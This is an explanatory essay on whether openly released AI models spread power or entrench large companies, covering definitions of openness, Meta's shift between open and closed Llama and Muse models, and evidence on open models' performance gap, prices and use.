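# Does "open" AI spread power or entrench large technology companies?

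## What "open" means in AI, and the argument that it leaves power concentrated

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) let anyone download their models, run them on their own machines and change them. Others keep their models on their own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Downloadable models are usually called "open" or "open source". The second term comes from ordinary software, where it implies that no one company controls the code, because anyone may read, copy and improve it. Supporters of open AI expect the same of AI models. They reason that if a start-up or a university can download a good model for free, it doesn't have to pay for access to one, and the largest companies lose some of their power.

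In August 2023, Widder, Whittaker and West replied in *Open (For Business)* that this expectation misjudges what goes into AI. They argued that free models leave the chips, the data and the route to customers under the control of the same few companies, and that talk of openness can strengthen those companies. David Gray Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University. Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. *Nature* published a later version of their paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, in November 2024. Some safety researchers have a different worry, that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

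### What goes into a model

A language model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task.

Producing the weights takes much more. Developers need training data, much of it text from the web, and code to prepare the data and run the training. They need people to label examples, compare the model's answers and filter out abuse, work that often goes to low-paid staff at outsourcing firms. They use software frameworks, toolkits of ready-made code. The two dominant ones, PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google, are already free. Developers also need compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run models.

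A developer can publish weights, data, code and documentation because they are files, but no licence can provide labour or compute. Most of the argument about power is based on this difference.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation under permissive licences, which allow nearly any use. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's or a partner's service. Three releases from early 2025 show how much room there is inside the word "open":

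| | Llama 4 | DeepSeek R1 | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta, the owner of Facebook | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company | Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit |
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Full training code | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Licence | Meta's own, with restrictions | MIT, a standard open-source licence | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |

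### Judging how open a model is

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argued for a six-step scale rather than sorting models into open and closed. The steps are: a model that never leaves the company, a staged release to growing groups of users, a hosted service such as a website, an interface through which other programs can call the model, downloadable weights, and a release of everything. Each step lets more people study the model but removes some of the developer's control over misuse. Widder and colleagues use this scale and find that people apply the word "open" along much of it, even to systems that offer little more than an interface and a licence.

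The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, released a pass-or-fail test for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. It requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Models whose developers forbid harmful uses therefore fail, including those under the Open Responsible AI Licenses, which *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) describes. To make the freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

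So at least some of the data themselves may stay private. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes a "heated debate" over that wording during drafting, and the debate continued after the text was finished. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024) objected that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training sets. Kühn, who works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity for software users' rights, also thought the Initiative had moved years too early and had weakened the standard so that existing systems could meet it. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, by the security technologist Schneier (2024), held that the training data *are* the source code of a neural network and suggested calling anything less "open weights".

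The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Developers are often allowed to train on data that they aren't allowed to share, such as medical records, Indigenous knowledge, and texts that are free to copy in one country but under copyright in another. The document also says that developers must share whatever data they lawfully can, which the Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, repeated in the comments under Schneier's post. But the definition itself asks only for a complete description of the data and lists of where to find the public and purchasable parts.

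Which side is right depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A clinic that wants a chatbot for its patients can fine-tune a model without seeing its training data. But a scientist who suspects that a model was trained on the test questions, or a novelist who wants to know whether it was trained on her books, needs the data or at least an accurate list of what it contains.

Most developers don't meet even the softer demand. When volunteers tried the draft definition on real systems, OLMo, Pythia (from the non-profit EleutherAI) and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok (from Elon Musk's AI company) did not. Two years later, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe the definition requires. The same report opens with a Swiss public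 consortium that did publish its weights, data and training code, so the finding applies to prominent releases, not to every release. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) still calls the definition of open-source AI unsettled, but advises the European Union to adopt the Initiative's version as the minimum for public funding.

A third method rates each part of a release separately instead of giving a single verdict. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse of Radboud University mark a release as open, partial or closed on each of 14 dimensions. Data and weights each have two dimensions, one for the base model and one for the version people use. The rest cover training code, six kinds of documentation (from a peer-reviewed paper to a description of the hardware), the licence, and how people get access.

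They applied this to 40 text generators and 6 image generators and concluded that many were "open weight" at best. Providers tended to withhold information about training and fine-tuning data, which would expose them to lawsuits and scientific criticism. They call it open-washing when a provider describes a system as open but withholds what openness should provide. In their account, a company announces an "open source" model in a blog post with a table of test scores, but never submits a paper that reviewers could check. They warn that if a licence alone determined whether a system counted as open, a company could put an approved licence on its weights, the most inscrutable part of the system, and get credit for openness.

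The scoring continues as the European Open Source AI Index, which its editors were still updating in July 2026. In the July 2025 ranking of 99 models, OLMo came first, DeepSeek R1 46th and Llama 4 63rd. DeepSeek V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, came 23rd, so a developer can be much more open about one model than another. A high rank does not mean that a model is independent of large companies, since OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper came 7th and Google's T5 17th.

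### The argument of "Open (For Business)"

A reader commenting on Schneier's post asked, "How useful is Open Source if you can't run the compiler?" A compiler turns source code into a working program, and anyone can run one on a laptop. The nearest equivalent in AI is training, which takes a data center. Widder and colleagues had based their argument on that difference a year earlier. They grant that openness can offer transparency, reuse and extension, and then examine how useful each is to somebody without a large company's resources.

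Transparency lets outsiders inspect a system, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. A skilled programmer can read ordinary code and tell roughly what it will do, but nobody can tell from reading a large model how it will behave in a particular hospital or courtroom. Inspecting a model therefore requires testing it, which someone has to pay for. Critics cite Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption code that protected about two-thirds of the world's websites. Anyone could have read the code and found the flaw, but the project ran on about $2,000 a year in donations, and nobody caught it in time.

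Reuse means putting an existing model to work. Downloading the model may be free, but running it for millions of users is expensive. Widder and colleagues cite an analyst's estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. They also cite Alpaca, a Stanford model small enough to run on a laptop, whose makers took down its public chatbot because of its cost and errors. These examples are from 2023, and the researchers call another of their cost estimates an armchair one. Cost is still an obstacle, though. In a 2026 survey reported by Mozilla, developers named infrastructure cost more often than any other difficulty with open models. Only 27 percent named it, however, so cost seems to hinder reuse more than prevent it.

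Extension means building on a model, nearly always by fine-tuning. Widder and colleagues call the results "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The company that trained the original has already decided what went into the data and what the model should refuse, and a fine-tuner inherits those decisions. The company can also study what outsiders have done with its model and put the best of it into its own products without paying for the work. The European index supports the claim of dependence, at least as to which models are built on which. In July 2025, 16 of its 99 entries were models that other organizations had built on one of Meta's Llama models.

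The comparison leaves out that people who have a model's weights on their own disk can keep using it even if its developer retires it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recount that many research teams built their work on OpenAI's closed "davinci" models and then found that the company had retired them.

Scarce inputs underlie all three limits. In this argument, compute is scarce because developers depend on Nvidia's chips, on CUDA, the proprietary software most of them use to train models on those chips, and on the handful of cloud companies that rent the chips out. Google built TensorFlow, a free framework, to run smoothly on chips of its own design, which draws users towards a paid service. Free data sets exist, but preparing them for training is expensive. The makers of BLOOM, a model from an international research collaboration, combined 498 data sets and filtered them partly by hand. OpenAI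 hired workers in Kenya, through the outsourcing firm Sama, to read and label horrific material at low wages. Companies publish almost nothing about such work, and few people count that omission as a lack of openness.

Even EleutherAI, which the paper describes as arguably the most open developer, relied on sponsors' money and Amazon's computers. The paper identifies one real exception, the BLOOM team, which trained its model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, but then ran it on Amazon's cloud. The Swiss consortium in Mozilla's report is a second exception, since it also trained on public supercomputers.

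### Three precedents from software

Widder and colleagues point to precedents in open-source software, which large companies first fought and then learned to use. In 1999 IBM put $1 billion into Linux, the free operating system, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google bought Android in 2005 and released it openly in 2007. Android attracted app developers, their apps attracted phone buyers, and Google gained a commanding position in mobile phones. By 2022 the British competition authority considered Google and Apple an effective duopoly, and the European Commission had fined Google $4.3 billion over its conduct. Amazon built its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, and began selling it as a cloud service in 2019. The head of MongoDB had already complained that cloud companies took all the value of open source and gave nothing back.

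Android is the only one of these cases in which the company that released the software gained the most from it. Openness hurt MongoDB, and IBM spent its money to weaken a dominant company, which is what supporters of open AI hope for. Each winner sold a complement to the free product. Two products are complements when one makes the other more valuable, as cheap models do for chips and cloud services. IBM sold computers and services that ran Linux, Google sold advertising that reached Android phones, and Amazon rented out the servers that ran the database. The precedents therefore support only the narrower claim that the gains from openness go to whoever owns a scarce complement to the free product, whether or not that company released it. In AI, that complement is usually compute or access to customers.

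The authors conclude that openness alone will neither democratize AI nor bring real competition to it, and that any remedy has to address the concentration itself, through measures such as antitrust enforcement and through alternatives to corporate infrastructure. Without such checks, they think open AI could concentrate power further. Whittaker was still as critical in an interview for the 2026 AI summit in India, saying that open-source AI offers "vibes-based" reassurance to countries afraid of depending on American or Chinese companies (Whittaker, 2026, in *Open Source*).

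They concede more than their title suggests, and take no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad. They agree that the most open systems allow audits that would otherwise be impossible, and that open models have extended access from a handful of companies to many more developers and academics. They consider fully open AI necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field, and closed data sets worse than open ones. Whittaker adds that a business that must keep its data in-house can do so by running a model on its own machines. Signal itself uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them.

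### What evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement is over what "democratize" means. Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo wrote in 2023 that an era of "LLM democratization" had begun (an LLM is a large language model), by which they meant cheap experiments with small models. But to democratize AI can mean that more people use it, that more people can build it, or that more people have a say in decisions about it, and a cheap download might do a great deal for the first and nothing for the last. Widder and colleagues accept a fair amount of the claim that open AI lets more people use the technology. They deny that it lets more people build it, if building means training a large model from scratch rather than adjusting someone else's. They are even more pessimistic about it giving more people a say, and a footnote records that more than one of them doubts AI can ever be democratized.

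Their argument also bundles together four claims about the world, any of which could be true without the rest.

One claim is that releasing a model openly serves the company that made it. Evidence on this includes what the company tells investors and what it does once the benefit shrinks, since a firm that gives models away for strategic reasons can be expected to stop when its strategy changes.

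Another claim is that open release does not change who can compete. Evidence for or against it would come from prices, market shares and the arrival of new developers. This claim is separate from the one about self-interest, because a company can act entirely in its own interest and still weaken a rival's hold on the market, as IBM did by supporting Linux.

They also argue that even fully open models depend on large companies. One can trace this dependence through funding and chips. How much control it gives the companies also matters, because a company that rents out servers does not automatically get a say in what its customers build on them.

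The last claim is that talk of openness steers regulation towards what companies want. Widder and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and a trade group representing IBM and Oracle pressed for lighter treatment of open-source AI while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. At about the same time, OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner, was urging governments to regulate models much more powerful than its own and leave current ones alone. Microsoft stood to gain from both positions. This lobbying is good evidence of what the companies wanted but much weaker evidence of what they got, which can only be determined from the laws themselves.

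The paper extends this suspicion to warnings about danger. It asks why, if a model is too risky to download, an equally powerful one is safe to rent from Microsoft or Google. Regulators now frame that question in terms of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow.

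## Meta's Llama and Muse models: open release by a large company

Meta released the weights of its main language models from 2023 to 2025, switched to closed models in April 2026, and began releasing weights again four months later. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls the company, explained his reasons for nearly every step, and they show why a large company might give a model away and when it might stop. The table lists the main releases. A model's size is the number of its weights, also called parameters.

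| Date | Model | Size | Access | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | 7 to 65 billion | Researchers, on application | Non-commercial research only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | Downloadable | Meta's own, with a user threshold |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 to 405 billion | Downloadable | Meta's own, with a user threshold |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 109 and 400 billion | Downloadable | Meta's own, with a user threshold |
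| April 2026 | Muse Spark | – | Closed | – |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | – | Closed | – |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Downloadable | Meta's own, with a revenue threshold |

### Llama and its licence

Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Five months later Meta made Llama 2 downloadable and allowed commercial use, under a licence it wrote itself.

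ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarizes the April 2024 licence for Llama 3. Developers could build on the model and distribute it if they displayed "Built with Meta Llama 3" on their products and followed Meta's acceptable use policy. They could not use its outputs to improve a competing language model. A company with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model until Meta granted it a separate licence. The limit was based on users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passed it later kept its rights. In practice, the clause shut out companies that were already very large, such as Google, Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

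Meta changed these terms over time. In July 2024 it let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, as long as the new model's name began with "Llama". Two months later it refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to companies based in the European Union.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter released with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He predicted that open AI models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix.

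Part of Zuckerberg's case for open release was that developers with the weights could fine-tune a model on their own data and keep sensitive data on their own machines. No supplier could change the model or raise the price on them. He also estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as running a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and he expected open models to become the long-term standard.

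Zuckerberg was open about what Meta would gain. Its apps reach people through Apple's phones, and Apple's rules and fees had limited what Meta could build. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*, reports that he called this experience a major reason for wanting open AI. Meta did not want to depend on a rival's model in the same way. It also wanted other companies to build tools and chips that worked well with Llama, which they would do only if they could use Llama. He thought Meta would lose little by giving a model away, because competitors would soon match any single model and Meta did not sell access to models. He also pointed to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its data-center designs. Suppliers standardized on the designs, and Meta saved billions of dollars.

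Zuckerberg also argued that openness would benefit the world at large by keeping power from concentrating in a few companies and letting outsiders examine models for faults. He expected large institutions to be able to use their greater computing power to hold off people who misused open models. Closing American models, he said, would deny them to start-ups and universities but would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

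Two of the reasons that concern Meta depend on its circumstances. A company that starts selling access to its models loses money by giving them away, and it has more to lose by releasing a model that rivals can't quickly match.

### The turn to closed models

A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier statement that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". By then Meta was rebuilding its AI division. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics had accused Meta of letting test answers into Llama 4's training data. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its own chief AI officer.

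Wang's group released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said that its new methods could match the larger Llama 4 model, Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models. Meta then began selling access to an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, for less than most comparable models cost. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other laboratories charged "very high margins". In 2024, he had said that Meta differed from the closed developers because it did not sell access to models.

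### The return of open weights

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg made the case for openness again in an essay on Meta's website, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that no single AI system or group of experts can be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things, so safety has to come from a balance of power. In his example, if only one person had a superhumanly good lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He called open source a force against centralization and said that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new AI division was up and running.

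Meta's main plan for spreading that power, though, is a personal assistant for everyone, which Meta would run on its own computers. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who want more compute would bid for it in an auction. This would let people use a powerful model while Meta keeps control of it. The argument about lawyers supports wide access, but it does not by itself support publishing weights, because a cheap closed service can also provide wide access. Zuckerberg also left out the advertising business that pays for all this, which had just brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter. He used "balance of power" 23 times and never used "advertising", according to a count by PPC Land, an advertising trade publication.

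Muse Glimmer came out the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compressed the model from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. Meta gave this model, its smallest Muse model, its most generous terms, an Apache 2.0 licence with no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses.

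The larger release followed on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each piece of text it produces, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that open weights help safety research. Meta had given the model extra safety training and judged that it met the company's thresholds for release. The home version needs two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, although Meta's open strategy began partly as a way to escape Apple. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the weights through their cloud services.

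Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of permitted uses, and a business that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's outputs and any model derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train on those outputs. Yet in his August essay, Zuckerberg had defended the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" and asked the US government not to restrict training on other models' outputs.

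The new threshold works out at $240 million a year, which many medium-sized companies exceed. While the Llama clause kept the model from a few giant rivals, this one gives Meta a claim on ordinary commercial customers. Lambert notes that other open developers use similar clauses to get a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell their models. He thinks that if anything limits the model's adoption, it will be this licence. He calls such terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. But he expects many developers to ignore the licence, as almost all of them ignored Llama's labelling rule, and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

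Meta introduced its strongest models in *Muse Wonder* (2026), three days before Muse Spark Open. Customers can use them only through Meta's programming interface and its coding tool. Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports Wang's explanation that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology. Muse Spark Open was not the newest Muse Spark either. Lambert thinks it is version 1.2 with added safety training, and version 1.3 had been on sale since early September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of version 1.3 when it launched.

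### Why a company gives a model away

The economics of complements explains much of this. Suppose a shop would pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant, which needs a model and a server to run it on. A model company charges $60 and a cloud company charges $40. Then someone releases an equally good model for free. If only one cloud company has servers, it can raise its price towards $100, because the assistant is still worth that much to the shop. But if ten cloud companies compete, and a server costs them $30 a month to run, the price falls towards $30 and the shop keeps most of the benefit. Who gains from the free model depends on how much competition there is to supply its complement, in this case servers.

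The main complement to Meta's AI models is its audience. Meta earns its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and cheaper AI lowers the cost of improving those apps, whoever does the work. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can also use advertising revenue to sell models at prices that hurt companies that sell nothing else.

The same reasoning shows when a company would stop releasing its models openly. If Meta gained $200 million a year from outsiders' work on a free model and could earn $50 million by selling access instead, it should give the model away. If selling access to a better model could earn $500 million, Meta should keep the weights private, even if outsiders' work were still worth $200 million. These figures are invented, and Meta has never published the real ones.

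Meta has described its experience with PyTorch, the framework it released in 2017. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that the industry's best developers now used the same tools as Meta's engineers, so Meta could easily adopt what they built. In February 2024 he added that open projects attract good recruits, and that products fit Meta's systems more easily when other companies standardize on its software. He gave no figure for PyTorch, but the benefits are plausible. Meta still relies on them, since the announcement of Muse Spark Open directs developers to PyTorch for fine-tuning.

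PyTorch is an imperfect comparison for Llama. A programmer who fixes a fault in PyTorch can send Meta the corrected lines, and everyone gets them in the next version. Nobody can merge the many fine-tuned copies of Llama back into the original in that way. Meta instead gets back ideas, test results and faster software for running the model, all of which its competitors can use too. Meta also handed PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022, which gave other companies a formal say in its future, but it has not done the same with Llama.

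The innovation economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits go to whoever controls the complementary assets, the specialized infrastructure and capabilities that a newcomer needs to turn the invention into a business. In AI, large companies already control much of the compute, the data from popular products, and the access to customers. The economists therefore expect a few companies to dominate even if knowledge about models spreads freely, with newcomers in subordinate roles. They suggest that governments could break up these assets or arrange shared access to them. Otherwise, they think, the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against its rivals. Meta fitted that description until April 2026, when developers learned how much they had depended on Meta continuing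 to find openness useful for competing.

### "We Have No Moat"

A Google engineer had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before *Old Moats for New Models* appeared. In *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, he argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open developers. In the weeks after the Llama leak, outsiders had run the model on a phone and fine-tuned it on a laptop in an evening. Because each experiment was cheap, they could improve small models faster than Google could retrain large ones. He predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and advised Google to release more of its own work.

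The prediction about small machines held up, as Muse Glimmer shows. The prediction that open models would come close to closed ones also held up, though Chinese companies contributed more to this than hobbyists did. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes several Chinese open-weight models whose performance rivals that of top American systems.

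Large models did not become a burden. Meta trained Muse Wonder in a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. It attributes Muse Wonder's better results on unfamiliar tasks to the larger underlying model. Customers also kept paying for closed models, as Zuckerberg's complaint about the margins implies. Google releases small open models, called Gemma, but still keeps its leading ones closed.

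The memo called Meta the one clear winner from the leak, because volunteers around the world were improving its design for free and Meta could put their work straight into its products. That was true of techniques for running and adapting Llama, but it didn't keep Meta ahead. Llama 4 got a lukewarm reception, and Meta says it then rebuilt its AI systems from first principles. The volunteers' work evidently didn't make up for whatever had gone wrong inside the company.

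### OpenAI and the AI Alliance

OpenAI moved away from openness before Meta did. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. A month later, in an email that OpenAI has since published, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. It offered GPT-3 only as a service, and in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, giving competition and safety as reasons.

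In January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. OpenAI and Meta started from opposite positions but now have much the same policy of giving away a good model and selling a better one.

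IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and public bodies, partly to make the case for open AI to policymakers. Several members sell complements to open models. AMD and Intel make chips that run them, and IBM sells the services that businesses need to use them. The universities have a different interest, since free models let their researchers do work they couldn't otherwise afford. The membership is good evidence that open AI has commercial backers, but it also shows that people outside those companies want it for their own reasons.

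### From motive to effect

Widder and colleagues are right that open release served Meta, as Zuckerberg himself said. The turn to closed models also fits their account, though Meta's reorganization and the security concerns it cites are other possible explanations. The reorganization can't explain why Meta put a finished model into its own app in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Security concerns might, but Meta has not explained why Muse Spark was too dangerous to release in April and a later version was safe in October.

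The releases may also have helped people outside Meta. The Next Web (2026) reports that developers built thousands of applications and research projects on Llama, as well as products that competed with Meta's. Meta cannot take back those developers' copies, so they can keep using them.

However, having a copy of an old model does not entitle anyone to the next one. The software engineer Osmani writes that many developers saw the closing of Muse Spark as a loss, although he thought competition, safety and regulation all gave Meta reason for caution. Developers who relied on Meta got no new weights from April 2025 to August 2026, while the rest of the field moved quickly. The August essay gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each release against them, but it does not oblige Meta to release anything, so these developers could face another such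 gap.

Developers could, however, use other companies' models. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than any Western one, apart from Muse Spark Open and one other new American model.

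## DeepSeek, Kimi and OLMo: what open release did for outsiders

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of R1 with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. R1 scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index of general ability. This suggests that Widder and colleagues overestimated how much compute newcomers need when they argued that newcomers have too little to train large models. Still, DeepSeek had the backing of a hedge fund, and most universities cannot afford that much computation.

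Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, was already releasing its Qwen models and also backs Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and a technical report. It also released some of the software for running the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. An improved version, K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot released its weights twelve days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent.

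### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|
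| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

An open model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out and grows until a better open model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Epoch AI instead averages the gap over time, and estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had estimated three months.

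The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of just over half a year in cybersecurity.

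A delay of several months matters only for work that the older models can't do. Mozilla estimated the delay for software tasks, measured by how long they would take a person. At the time, open and closed models could both handle tasks of under eight hours, and neither could handle tasks of over twelve. Only closed models could handle the tasks in between, a lead of about four months.

Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less compute. By Epoch's estimates, which are rough for closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months after GPT-5's release, using less than a tenth of the compute. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain some of this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect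 outputs from American models. If so, closed developers funded part of what the open models can do, and the open models would improve more slowly without closed ones to learn from. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that this kind of copying is getting harder. Much of a coding agent's skill now comes from practice tasks its developer built, which are easier to hide than a model's answers.

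### Prices

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Mozilla found that the price per token of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Better chips and competition between closed developers caused some of that fall, so open release can't account for all of it.

Comparing the prices of open and closed models at a given time gives better evidence. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average. They attribute the low price of open models to competition among the many companies that host them. Customers can choose among these hosts, like the shop with ten cloud companies.

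The newest open models are less of a bargain. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such rise Mozilla recorded for an open model. However, any other host could offer the same weights for less, which gave DeepSeek's customers an alternative that OpenAI's would not have had.

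### Who uses open models

Nobody knows how much people use open models, because only the owner of a downloaded copy can see what it does. The available counts are all partial. Two use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, and Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers with the research firm SlashData.

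| Count | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter traffic, 2025 study (Nagle and Yue) | Closed models had about 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue | About 99% of the market, including chatbot subscriptions |
| OpenRouter traffic, August 2026 (Mozilla) | Eight of the ten most used models were open-weight, seven of them Chinese | Customers who buy directly from a developer |
| Hugging Face downloads of new models, August 2024 to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | Chinese developers had 17.1%, American ones 15.8% | Closed models, and all use after the download |
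| Developer survey, 2026 (Mozilla) | 79% used open models and 71% closed ones, with 50% using both | How much they used each |

The two seemingly contradictory OpenRouter results come from different years, and the traffic changed in between. According to MIT Sloan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held most of the closed share in the earlier study. In a later snapshot, the investor Tunguz reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models accounted for 69 percent of tokens. OpenRouter's data probably overstates their share of overall use, though. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it partly because OpenRouter attracts traffic for models that customers can't easily get elsewhere, while someone who wants only Claude can go to Anthropic.

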